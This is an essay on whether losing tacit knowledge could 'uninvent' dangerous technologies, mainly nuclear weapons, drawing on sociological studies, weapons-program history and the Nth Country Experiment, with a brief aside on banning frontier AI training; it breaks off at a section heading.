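# Loss of tacit knowledge as a way to uninvent dangerous technology

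## What does it mean to uninvent a technology?

Uninvention is the loss of the knowledge needed to make a technology, so that anyone who wants it back has to invent it again rather than copy what earlier makers did. The word is familiar from arguments about nuclear disarmament, which nearly always use it to say that the bomb can't be uninvented. According to this reasoning, people would still know how to build warheads even if governments dismantled every one, so disarmament could only be temporary. *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), by a group of Harvard scholars, likened the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire and said that "it cannot be undone".

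Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, and his colleague Graham Spinardi thought this largely wrong. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that some of what a bomb designer knows has never been written down. If design work stops and no new generation learns from the old one, that knowledge will be lost when the people who have it die. They accepted that the physics would survive. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper piece for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they wrote that the contents of the physics textbooks will not vanish short of social catastrophe.

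The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the Harvard group also talked of reinvention. They wrote that if all the arsenals were destroyed, the knowledge of how to reinvent them would remain. In the book version of their article, *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that this assumes the necessary knowledge would survive intact, as it would if all of it were written down.

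The same question arises for artificial intelligence. Suppose governments banned training the most capable general AI models and publishing methods for training them. Would the know-how fade as the people who had it changed careers and died, or would the papers, software and trained models already in circulation be enough to start again?

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi call knowledge explicit when people can put it into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and share it in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can, so it is hard to pass on through documents alone.

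The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", such as how to ride a bicycle. A cyclist stays upright by coordinating a complicated pattern of muscular acts. She must in some sense know how to perform them, since she does perform them, but she may have no idea what they are, or quite a wrong one, and still cycle just as well. Polanyi's explanation was that she attends to the ride and merely relies on the separate movements. If she switched her attention wholly to the movements, she would no longer be able to ride. He thought the same held for a doctor recognising a disease or a taxonomist classing an insect, who both need years of practice before the textbooks they have read are any use to them.

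On Polanyi's account, filming the cyclist and writing down the movements would not capture the whole skill. He accepted that motion studies identify some of the acts that make up a skill and can help in training, but he held that they are always incomplete, and that a learner who has mastered the separate acts must still find the knack of combining them. In his view, a teacher gives instructions and examples, and a pupil who succeeds in an intelligent effort to follow them discovers something that the teacher was unable to say.

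If Polanyi is right, written instructions always depend on the reader already being able to do part of the job. A manual that practitioners write for one another may seem complete to them, but a reader two generations later who has never seen the work done may be unable to follow it.

### The laser study

Polanyi drew his examples from everyday skill and from psychology. The British sociologist Harry Collins extended the idea to working laboratories. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins was wandering around the laboratories of the University of Essex in 1970, looking for a topic for his master's thesis, and ended up writing about a group that was trying to reproduce a new type of laser.

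The TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric") was a carbon dioxide laser that worked at a much higher gas pressure than its predecessors. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, interviewed their staff, and then visited the five North American laboratories where the technique had come from.

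Nobody Collins interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several people had tried, using preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, somebody moved to another laboratory to work for a time. Visitors often went home, built a laser that failed, and had to call or visit again. Two interviewees had tried to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

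Part of the trouble was that the successful builders did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British group tried to work to that standard and could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

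It is harder to say how much of this knowledge nobody could have written down. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and Collins found scientists who answered every question a visitor asked but volunteered nothing. One said that he told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The early journal articles served mainly to claim priority. A later article was far more thorough, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build from it, and began by phoning its authors to check that the stated tolerances were correct. Collins did not yet know how that attempt would end. He also warned that a new experimental technique was an unusually favourable case for his thesis. The study is therefore good evidence that the existing papers were not enough, but weaker evidence that no paper could have been enough.

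He later studied a case in which the gap lasted much longer. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals have an extremely high quality factor, up to 400 million. The quality factor measures how long an object rings after being struck. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, recounts that for about twenty years nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 50 million. A team at Glasgow University got above 100 million in June 1999, after a visit to Moscow and two working visits by a Russian colleague to Glasgow. One of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present, so the team had evidently learned the skill.

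With both the laser and the sapphire, people who lacked the necessary skill gained it by spending time with someone who had it. If practice stops for long enough, no one with the skill will be left to learn from.

### Four kinds of loss

Collins defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. The two cases differ, and people discussing lost know-how often mix in two other kinds of loss that have little to do with individual skill.

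The first kind of tacit knowledge is skill that cannot be written down. The purest example on Collins's list is the ability to speak one's native language in acceptable sentences, which people acquire by immersion without knowing how they do it. Philosophers disagree over whether any ability is permanently impossible to describe, but Collins points out that the dispute makes little difference to an experimenter who needs the ability now. People can regain such a skill only through practice, by apprenticeship if an expert is alive and by trial and error if not. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Palaeolithic-style stone tools. The archaeologists had some guidance, since they can partly reconstruct how a toolmaker worked by fitting the waste flakes back onto the finished tool. Even so, nobody can be sure whether they have recovered the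 old skill or created a new one with similar results.

A great deal of know-how could be written down but hasn't been. The expert may be keeping a trade secret, or the journal may have had no room. Collins adds cases where the expert does not realise that the novice needs telling, or has never noticed a habit of their own that matters. While the experts are alive, others can easily recover the knowledge by watching and questioning them and writing down the answers. After the experts have died, recovery may have to wait until science explains what they were doing or somebody builds a machine that does the job without the skill. A government that wanted to keep the option of reviving the technology could prevent much of this loss by recording its experts before they retire, so this is the less dependable kind of loss for uninvention.

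An organisation can also lose its working relations. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, grew to several thousand staff, none of whom could have built a bomb alone. People in such a place know whom to ask and whose judgement to rely on. In the sapphire case, a few days in Moscow led the Glasgow physicists to trust their Russian colleagues' result, though they had not seen a high reading there, and that trust kept them going through months of failure. Rehiring the same people would not automatically restore such relations, which presumably have to grow again through joint work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) bases its account of disarmament on this wider view. It treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" it.

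A technology also depends on suppliers and equipment. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis gives an incomplete list of what a would-be nuclear state requires. Alongside physicists and chemists, it includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power and a test site. A country that has closed its plants can rebuild them with money and time, so long as someone still knows how to make what goes into them. If the suppliers' own craft has died out, the shortage of equipment becomes a shortage of skill. Buying the equipment abroad only partly solves this, because the buyer still needs time to learn to operate it, as MacKenzie and Spinardi say of Iraq.

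### The argument in steps

MacKenzie and Spinardi's case concerns mainly unwritten skill, of both sorts. Set out in order, it runs as follows.

1. Making the technology takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. Tacit knowledge lives in practitioners, who hand it on by working alongside their successors.
3. In a long hiatus, a period in which nobody designs, builds or tests the technology, the practitioners retire and die without successors.
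4. The documents, drawings and artefacts that remain do not contain enough to make the technology work.
5. Whoever wants the technology again must therefore repeat much of the original trial and error, and the effort resembles reinvention more than copying.

Steps 2 and 3 follow fairly directly from what tacit knowledge is if the hiatus is complete, since even one laboratory that carried on in secret would keep the skill alive. Most of the dispute is about steps 1 and 4, which are factual claims that may be true of some technologies and not others. MacKenzie and Spinardi used most of their article to establish both steps for nuclear weapons, drawing on the history of bomb programmes and interviews with nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff. The case of the TEA laser supports both steps for a small device in its first few years.

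Step 5 leaves open how long reinvention would take, but the laser study suggests it can be quick where the surrounding skills are strong. Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the device without consulting the literature, and noted that a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version.

### How strong the claim is

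According to the summary of MacKenzie and Spinardi's article, the loss of tacit knowledge would uninvent nuclear weapons "in an important (though qualified) sense". The qualification is that people could still make them again, though it would be harder and slower. In the book version, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that regaining a dead skill is not necessarily any easier than acquiring it was in the first place, but they also list reasons why bomb-makers might have an easier time than their predecessors, including knowing that a bomb is possible.

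They suggest that a hiatus of "say, two generations" would be long enough, which reads as an illustration rather than an estimate. The figure fits the logic of step 3 reasonably well. A designer who joins at 25 in the last year before a halt turns 65 forty years later, so after two generations hardly anyone with first-hand experience would still be working, and few would be alive to ask. After a pause of five or ten years, most of the practitioners would still be available, though perhaps out of practice.

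MacKenzie and Spinardi expressly left aside whether such a hiatus is desirable or likely, or would last. They also did not think that the decay of skill would be enough to uninvent the bomb. That would also take control over fissile materials, the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs, and a change in what governments believe to be in their interest. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction in a physical system, which slows things down and may steady a situation that would otherwise be unstable. After a long hiatus, even a state with detailed records of the original work would need considerable effort to rebuild an arsenal. If it also had to produce new fissile material, they could imagine other countries detecting the attempt before it succeeded, in a world with open borders and capable intelligence agencies.

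## How much of building a nuclear weapon could not be written down?

MacKenzie and Spinardi used three kinds of evidence to argue that documents alone would not be enough to build a nuclear weapon: the wartime history of Los Alamos, their interviews with weapons designers, and the record of how the bomb spread from one country to another. They thought that no single kind was compelling, but that all three together showed that tacit knowledge was important. An American experiment in the 1960s, in which three young physicists tried to design a bomb from unclassified literature, seems to be evidence against their view.

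### From forty people to three thousand

By early 1943, physicists had more or less worked out the idea of an atomic bomb. When Los Alamos opened that spring, the theorist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures on what physicists already knew, much of it in numbers. Some physicists thought little else remained to be done. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because once the reactors had produced enough plutonium, putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious." J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems.

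The first staffing plan reflected this confidence. *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* recounts that the physicist John Manley drew it up in the autumn of 1942 and allowed for 43 people: six theorists with six assistants, twelve experimentalists with fourteen assistants, and five secretaries. Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

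Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos, but most of it came from practical jobs that had looked simple in advance. The scientists had expected to buy some of the hardware from the armed forces, but the forces made nothing suitable, so the scientists had to design most of it themselves. In the spring of 1944 they discovered that reactor plutonium behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied until then, and by July they had abandoned one of their two main designs. Oppenheimer nearly resigned. The replacement design relied on physics and engineering that the staff knew less well. Their early theoretical work on it was too formal to be much help, and they got most of their intuitive grasp of the problem from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist in fluid motion. The laboratory also hired an entomologist and other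 biologists because they were good at handling very small samples. Manley had planned a laboratory like a university physics department, but by 1945 it had become a large engineering organisation in which most recruits had a narrow, specialised task.

The story shows that knowing the physics was far from enough to build the bomb. It is less informative about tacit knowledge, because Los Alamos was doing the work for the first time. Much of what the staff lacked in 1943 was information that nobody had yet, such as how reactor plutonium behaves, and they could write it down once they had found it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that what was missing might have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They think the history suggests otherwise, but only tentatively, since historians of the project had not been investigating that question. The staff numbers also reflect wartime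 urgency and the cost of the plutonium, of the order of a billion dollars. With so much at stake, the managers had no reason to cut back on trials.

### What the weapons designers told their interviewers

By the late 1980s, the American weapons laboratories had been recording what they knew for more than forty years. They had turned much of it into computer programs, called codes, that simulated nuclear explosions and typically ran to between 100,000 and a million lines. Some staff found the work routine and even dull. If tacit knowledge were only what people had not yet got round to writing down, little of it should have been left.

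MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers and the computing experts who supported them. They asked only about unclassified matters, and about how weapons were designed rather than the features of particular weapons. The designers described their computer codes as approximations that left out important pieces of physics. One said the codes explained at best 95 per cent of physical phenomena, and sometimes only 50 per cent. A prediction within 25 per cent of the measured explosive energy counted as pretty good, and a code sometimes gave the right answer without anyone knowing why.

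Designers relied on what they called judgment to decide how far to trust a computer code. This was a feel for what would work and for how much the small irregularities of a real weapon would matter. They said they had acquired it over years of working under senior colleagues and comparing their predictions with the results of nuclear tests. One designer tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but couldn't, because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

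According to the interviewees, a new designer with a background in relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee said the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about forty at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, and thirty at Los Alamos, so the total depends on who is regarded as fully experienced. In *The Less Apparent Component*, his article for the CIA journal, Dennis puts the number at only fifty even at the height of the Cold War. On any of these counts, the group was so small that a few years of retirements without recruitment could substantially reduce it.

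Designers relied on their colleagues' judgment as well as their own. Colleagues reviewed every design intensively before it went into production, and senior designers checked how younger ones interpreted their results. A Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test, and that he had seen men in tears over how their ideas were received. A country that wanted to recover this kind of judgment would have to rebuild the community of reviewers as well as train individuals.

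The factories depended on unwritten skill too. According to one account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and workers in the production plants learned how to fill the gaps in the specifications. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, the plant sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the flaw mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

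This testimony may be biased, because many of the designers were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that their skill depended on tests was a useful argument against it. Spinardi later wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (1998) that the content and significance of tacit knowledge are always open to debate in principle, and that the disagreements line up with social interests. He and MacKenzie had looked for signs of such bias and found that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The computer specialists might have been expected to claim that their codes were sufficient, but they did not, and some gave good reasons for thinking that the codes were insufficient. This makes it unlikely that the designers had invented or greatly inflated the importance of judgment to protect their jobs.

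A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons. The armed services wanted warheads that were small and light for their power, and designers met this demand by working close to the point where a slight error could make a weapon fail. Everyone involved agreed that this work required experienced judgment. Larger, more basic weapons leave more room for error, and their need for such judgment is more open to dispute. A country starting again after a long break would presumably begin with a basic weapon, so the interviews are much better evidence about maintaining an advanced arsenal than about building a first bomb.

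The abandoned textbook doesn't prove that nobody could have written one, either. An article posted on the website of the Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico disarmament organisation, describes a new three-year course at Los Alamos, which took a dozen carefully selected future weapons designers every two years. A former head of the weapons-design group, brought back at 67 to lecture, was writing one of the course's basic textbooks. The laboratory evidently thought that a good deal more could be written down, but also that students needed to hear it from someone who had done the work.

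### How the bomb spread

If documents were enough, a country with fissile material and a full description of a bomb should have been able to build one without much further research. If tacit knowledge mattered, such a country would still have had to repeat much of the original work, and its bomb might have differed from the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared these expectations with what happened. They give these approximate dates for the first five nuclear powers:

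| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 |

All four of the later programmes took longer than the first, although their scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

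The Soviet bomb project is the best test of how much documents can convey. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had worked on central parts of the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it. No member of the Soviet team had worked on the American project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's material in the second half of 1945. They had been working on their own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one.

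The copy took four years, with Stalin's full backing. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the design laboratory, an official asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The physicists had little experience of production engineering, and in 1948 the project had to bring in a senior mechanical engineer to take charge of it. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. He had some reason to play down the spies' contribution, since he was describing his own team's achievement. The documents did save some effort by giving the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. The finished bomb differed only slightly from the original.

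More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, several of them in important roles. When Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, they had to leave their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory, hoping it would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially useful because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of what the laboratory had done. The veterans could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about how to make the parts, because none of them had taken part in some of the work at Los Alamos.

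The British had also expected a small effort. A 1944 plan called for fewer than 400 staff in the whole atomic research establishment, including those working on reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 people in non-industrial posts, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon alone. Britain had set out to copy an existing bomb, but William Penney, the head of the project, altered the design in 1950 because of safety concerns. His team changed it again in 1951, so the bomb Britain eventually tested was not a copy.

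According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's theory, the British, who had worked alongside experienced bomb-makers, should have had a large advantage over the Soviets, who had only documents. Yet the British took a year longer to copy the bomb. The likely explanation is that the Soviet team got whatever it asked for, while British officials with other priorities obstructed the release of skilled staff and Britain had less to spend on fissile material. But if money and priority can outweigh direct personal experience, the length of a programme is weak evidence of how hard its unwritten part was.

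Pakistan's case is less well documented. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb tested successfully in 1966. Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master part of it, and one official reportedly remarked that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis adds that, according to press reports, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and that this seems to have sped up the programme very little. If those reports are accurate, they are unusually valuable, because they show that Pakistan had both the material and the instructions and still lacked something. But the evidence for them comes mainly from officials and from a scientist with a reputation to defend, so they can't be relied on heavily.

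As far as anyone knows, France and China did not try to copy an existing bomb. French scientists had taken part in the wartime project, but they worked on producing fissile material. The French programme employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those who produced plutonium, and about three times as many two years later. Its main task was solving practical problems. The Soviet Union broke its promise to give China a prototype. Soviet weapons designers visited, but their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet experts left in 1960, the designers among them left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and found useful. China's effort took about nine years and involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for uranium.

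The last case comes from inside the United States. When the government opened Livermore in September 1952, its cleared staff could see all the data and drawings that Los Alamos had produced. But they lacked easy contact with the people there, who resented Teller, Livermore's founder, for his criticism of their laboratory. Few of the new staff had designed a weapon before. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, were failures, and the first left the tower that had held the bomb still standing. Its first test of a hydrogen bomb, a year later, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory did not have a success until March 1955.

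Livermore is useful evidence because its designers could draw on the national stock of fissile material, so none of the delay came from producing it. But they had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and had used a novel approach in both of the first two tests, so we can't tell whether they would have failed with a bomb built to the existing drawings. The case does show that, even with full access to another laboratory's records, the newcomers lacked the judgment to foresee that their own ideas would fail.

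### How far the record supports the inference

The main weakness in the history of the five countries is that each had to produce its own uranium or plutonium while designing a bomb. Production was usually by far the larger task. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors peaked at 45,000, about fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start, and that urgency, money and equipment also affected the pace. They rule out any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon".

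The table above is therefore weak evidence for their thesis. The problems that occupied the teams are better evidence. In every programme with a reasonably full history, these were mostly practical. People who knew the principle, and in some cases had the drawings, spent years learning to make materials and components that met the requirements. The Soviet, British, French and Chinese accounts all describe such difficulties, which would have arisen whoever supplied the fissile material. But some of the practical knowledge may have been secret rather than tacit. British scientists, for instance, had to repeat experiments because the numerical results, which are explicit knowledge, were in files at Los Alamos.

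A second difficulty is that the first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi, writing before North Korea's first test, acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their view, on which newcomers working without experienced colleagues ought to fail at first, as Collins's laser builders did. The two findings are compatible if the newcomers' failures came earlier, while they were developing the components. Because fissile material was so expensive, every government had good reason to spend heavily on component trials before risking a full test. On this reading, the successes show that a determined state can reinvent the missing skills without relying on luck or an apprenticeship, and the thousands of staff show roughly how much work that takes.

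The hydrogen bomb fits the thesis less well, even though it might seem to demand more skill because it uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were also more confident that they could predict the behaviour of the additional stage from explicit knowledge. Four later programmes are too few for a firm conclusion, and the Americans had lost time to doubts about whether such a weapon was possible at all. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first step into nuclear weapons than for later ones. If so, that is mildly encouraging for uninvention, because a country starting from nothing would have to begin with the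 harder step.

The later programmes did start with knowledge that would survive any hiatus, because it was not tacit and any library could preserve it. Before Hiroshima, the Soviet government funded only modest research because it was not convinced that a bomb was feasible. Afterwards it made the bomb a top priority. Britain's test in 1952 undermined the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb, and China's in 1964 undermined the belief that only a highly industrialised country could. The official American history, published in 1945, disclosed that the American project had produced two usable materials, which allowed the Soviet team to concentrate on one at first.

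Later programmes could also pick up some of the necessary skills outside the weapons laboratories. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that nuclear states almost never recruited foreign weapons scientists. They educated their own people and sent some of them abroad to train in nuclear laboratories, often under the heading of civilian energy, before bringing them home. South Africa sent five future laboratory heads to a single American laboratory. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly note that nuclear power and conventional explosives research keep relevant skills in use. When they say that a country succeeded without contact with earlier bomb-makers, they mean people who had designed a bomb. The country's scientists may have had expert teachers in almost everything else, and a pause in weapons work alone would leave most of those teachers in place.

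Carrigan also gives an example that suggests how small some of the gaps are. Iranian engineers had all the information and materials they needed to build uranium centrifuges, but many of the machines destroyed themselves because of a trivial-seeming habit of the technicians who assembled them. This was a textbook example of missing tacit knowledge, and she estimates that it probably delayed the programme by some weeks. A bomb project will run into many such problems, and their total delay is what matters for uninvention. Iraq, which bought a great deal of modern equipment and still had no bomb by 1991, is the usual example of such problems adding up to years.

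All these programmes may have done more than they needed to, since every well-documented one treated its first bomb as a step towards a larger and more advanced arsenal. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that anyone who got hold of fissile material could make a crude bomb with ordinary skills. He later put his name to a more cautious assessment that the work would need specialists from several fields and was unlikely to go smoothly without someone who had hands-on experience. Edward Teller dismissed the idea of a bomb built in a garage as a myth. MacKenzie and Spinardi preferred the cautious assessment but said they could not rule out a low-skill route, since nobody is known to have tried one.

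### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore had tested part of this question thirty years before MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote. In the early 1960s, American analysts worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of other states would acquire the bomb. In the spring of 1964, the laboratory hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates and asked them to design a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records, though government reviewers have blacked out most of the technical content.

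The first two recruits were David Dobson, from Berkeley, and David Pipkorn, from the University of Illinois. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. None of them had worked on weapons. Their doctoral research had been on radioactive decay, solids and very low temperatures. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that they arrived without training in several of the fields that a weapon designer uses and knew little even about reactors.

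They had to produce a credible design for a bomb powerful enough that a few would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could read anything unclassified. When they wanted a calculation or an experiment, they described it in writing and the laboratory's staff carried it out, using only techniques from the open literature. They also had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because the organisers were afraid that an experienced designer might give something away without saying it, through raised eyebrows or a look of surprise.

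The organisers also narrowed the problem a great deal. They let the physicists assume that their imaginary country had the fissile material, and they ruled out questions of engineering and fabrication. In an appendix to the official summary, the country is assumed to have explosives plants, workshops and a testing facility, as well as a plutonium production plant whose running costs included the wages of several hundred people.

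Dobson and Selden submitted their final design in December 1966. The project had taken about three person-years, nearly half of it spent on the final report and other paperwork. They had chosen the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because it had more potential for development and partly because it was more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that this was a logical choice for a scientist, but that a real government might care more about quick results. Dobson and Selden believed that their atomic bomb was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

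The experiment is now commonly cited as evidence that nuclear weapons involve no secret knowledge. Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003) reported that three researchers with no nuclear knowledge had shown they could design a working bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concluded that access to plutonium or uranium, not scientific know-how, was the limiting factor for a new nuclear state.

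The historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein doubts that the design would have worked as intended. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) went through the uncensored parts of the laboratory's own review. According to the review, Livermore's detailed calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and their confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The most favourable verdict he could find was James Frank's, as Dobson remembered it decades later. Frank, the senior designer who edited the reports, had told the pair that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein pointed out that this could mean almost anything, and guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most.

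Documents released since then make the experiment look more successful than he acknowledged. According to the 1969 report, Frank told official audiences that the experiment's success was one of only two facts about it that were not secret. The same report records that the laboratory gave the physicists the results of an imaginary test in April 1967 and celebrated with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". A State Department notice called the design workable. The laboratory's experts seem to have expected a substantial explosion, though perhaps not the one the physicists had predicted. Outsiders cannot check this without the censored passages.

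Even on this more generous reading, the experiment bears on only part of the thesis. It suggests that by the mid-1960s the open literature held enough for very good physicists to work out a plausible design on paper. When someone in the audience asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and said that these three were in the top quarter of new American doctorates. They also had help from skilled experimenters and programmers, whose competence alone may have contributed more than the rules intended. Still, their progress counts against the claim that bomb design is a craft passed on only from master to apprentice.

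The experiment could not show whether the three physicists could have built their design. The Soviet and British teams also had a design early on, and theirs was better because it came from a bomb that had already exploded. They then spent years on the engineering and fabrication that Livermore had excluded from the experiment. In his introduction to the briefings, Frank said that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would feel that transferring knowledge and understanding was much more difficult and at least as important.

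Dobson and Selden could also hand their design to people who had spent their careers building and testing bombs, and who could check it with codes calibrated against real explosions. Wellerstein argues that the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon today is having any confidence that it will work as expected, and that American and Soviet confidence came from thousands of test explosions. Two generations after the last test, a new team might well arrive at a similar design from the same sort of literature, but it would have no experienced designers to ask and would have to explode a bomb to find out whether the design worked.

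## What happened to weapons knowledge when nuclear testing stopped?

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992 and stopped developing new warheads at about the same time. The pause that followed is only a partial test of MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis, because the laboratories stayed open, kept their records and still had to look after thousands of weapons. An earlier pause, from 1958 to 1961, was much shorter but had a clearer outcome, because testing resumed and the designers could see how accurate their beliefs had been.

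### The moratorium of 1958–61

For three years from 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain voluntarily stopped testing. Older staff at the American laboratories described the period to MacKenzie and Spinardi for *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Designers could not check their computer codes against tests, and they came to rely on the codes more and trust them more. Some senior people left towards the end of the pause. One interviewee said that designers began to believe their calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". Another remembered colleagues losing touch with reality.

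This confidence disappeared soon after testing resumed. Many weapons contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays over years, and an underground test showed that the designers had severely underestimated how much the decay affected a weapon's performance. According to one account, the result immediately cast doubt on many of the country's weapons.

Over these three years, designers seem to have lost some of their habit of doubting the codes, which they had picked up from watching real explosions miss the predicted figures. That habit was a large part of what they meant by judgment, and it weakened while most of the people who had it were still at work, since three years is too short for a generation to retire. Designers had not forgotten how ageing affected their weapons, because they had never properly understood it. The evidence that the habit faded comes from what a few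 interviewees remembered some thirty years later, when many weapons designers were arguing against a test ban.

Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they now understood the tritium problem well. But they said that the weapons of that era had more margin for error than later ones, so a similar mistake about a modern warhead could matter more.

### Accidental uninvention

By the time MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, the American, British and Russian governments had all stopped testing, and a permanent ban looked likely. They suggested that an end to testing could lead to an "accidental uninvention". A state would keep its weapons, with no intention of giving them up, but would gradually lose the judgment it needed to assess them.

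A state needs this judgment even if it never designs another weapon, because its existing weapons change. Their materials decay and corrode, and maintenance staff replace the worst parts. The new parts are never exactly like the old ones. A supplier may have gone out of business, a safety rule may now forbid one of the original materials, and the people doing the work are usually not those who did it first. (Fogbank, a warhead material that the United States had to relearn how to make, is the best-known example of the trouble this can cause.) Somebody must decide whether each difference matters. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected these decisions to fall to people who had never taken a design all the way to a test.

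Designers had also relied on tests to find out when they were wrong. When scientists disagree about a controversial experiment, they often can't settle whether it was done properly, because they don't independently know what the result should have been. Nuclear weapons designers seldom had this problem. They hardly ever disagreed about whether a test had failed, though they could argue at length about why. Without tests, a designer who is wrong about an ageing warhead may never find out. Outsiders would find it just as hard to detect an accidental uninvention, because the weapons would still be in their bunkers and experts would still be vouching for them.

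Some of the designers shared this worry. In 1993 Los Alamos, which had built the first bomb, gathered 22 of its leading current and retired staff to discuss the laboratory's future. One of them predicted that far too many people would be willing to certify new or modified weapons on very little data. Another said plenty of people would be ready to certify untested weapons, especially their own designs, and that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons altogether. The second speaker may have meant this mainly as an argument for keeping tests, but no one at the meeting is recorded as disagreeing.

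### Stockpile stewardship

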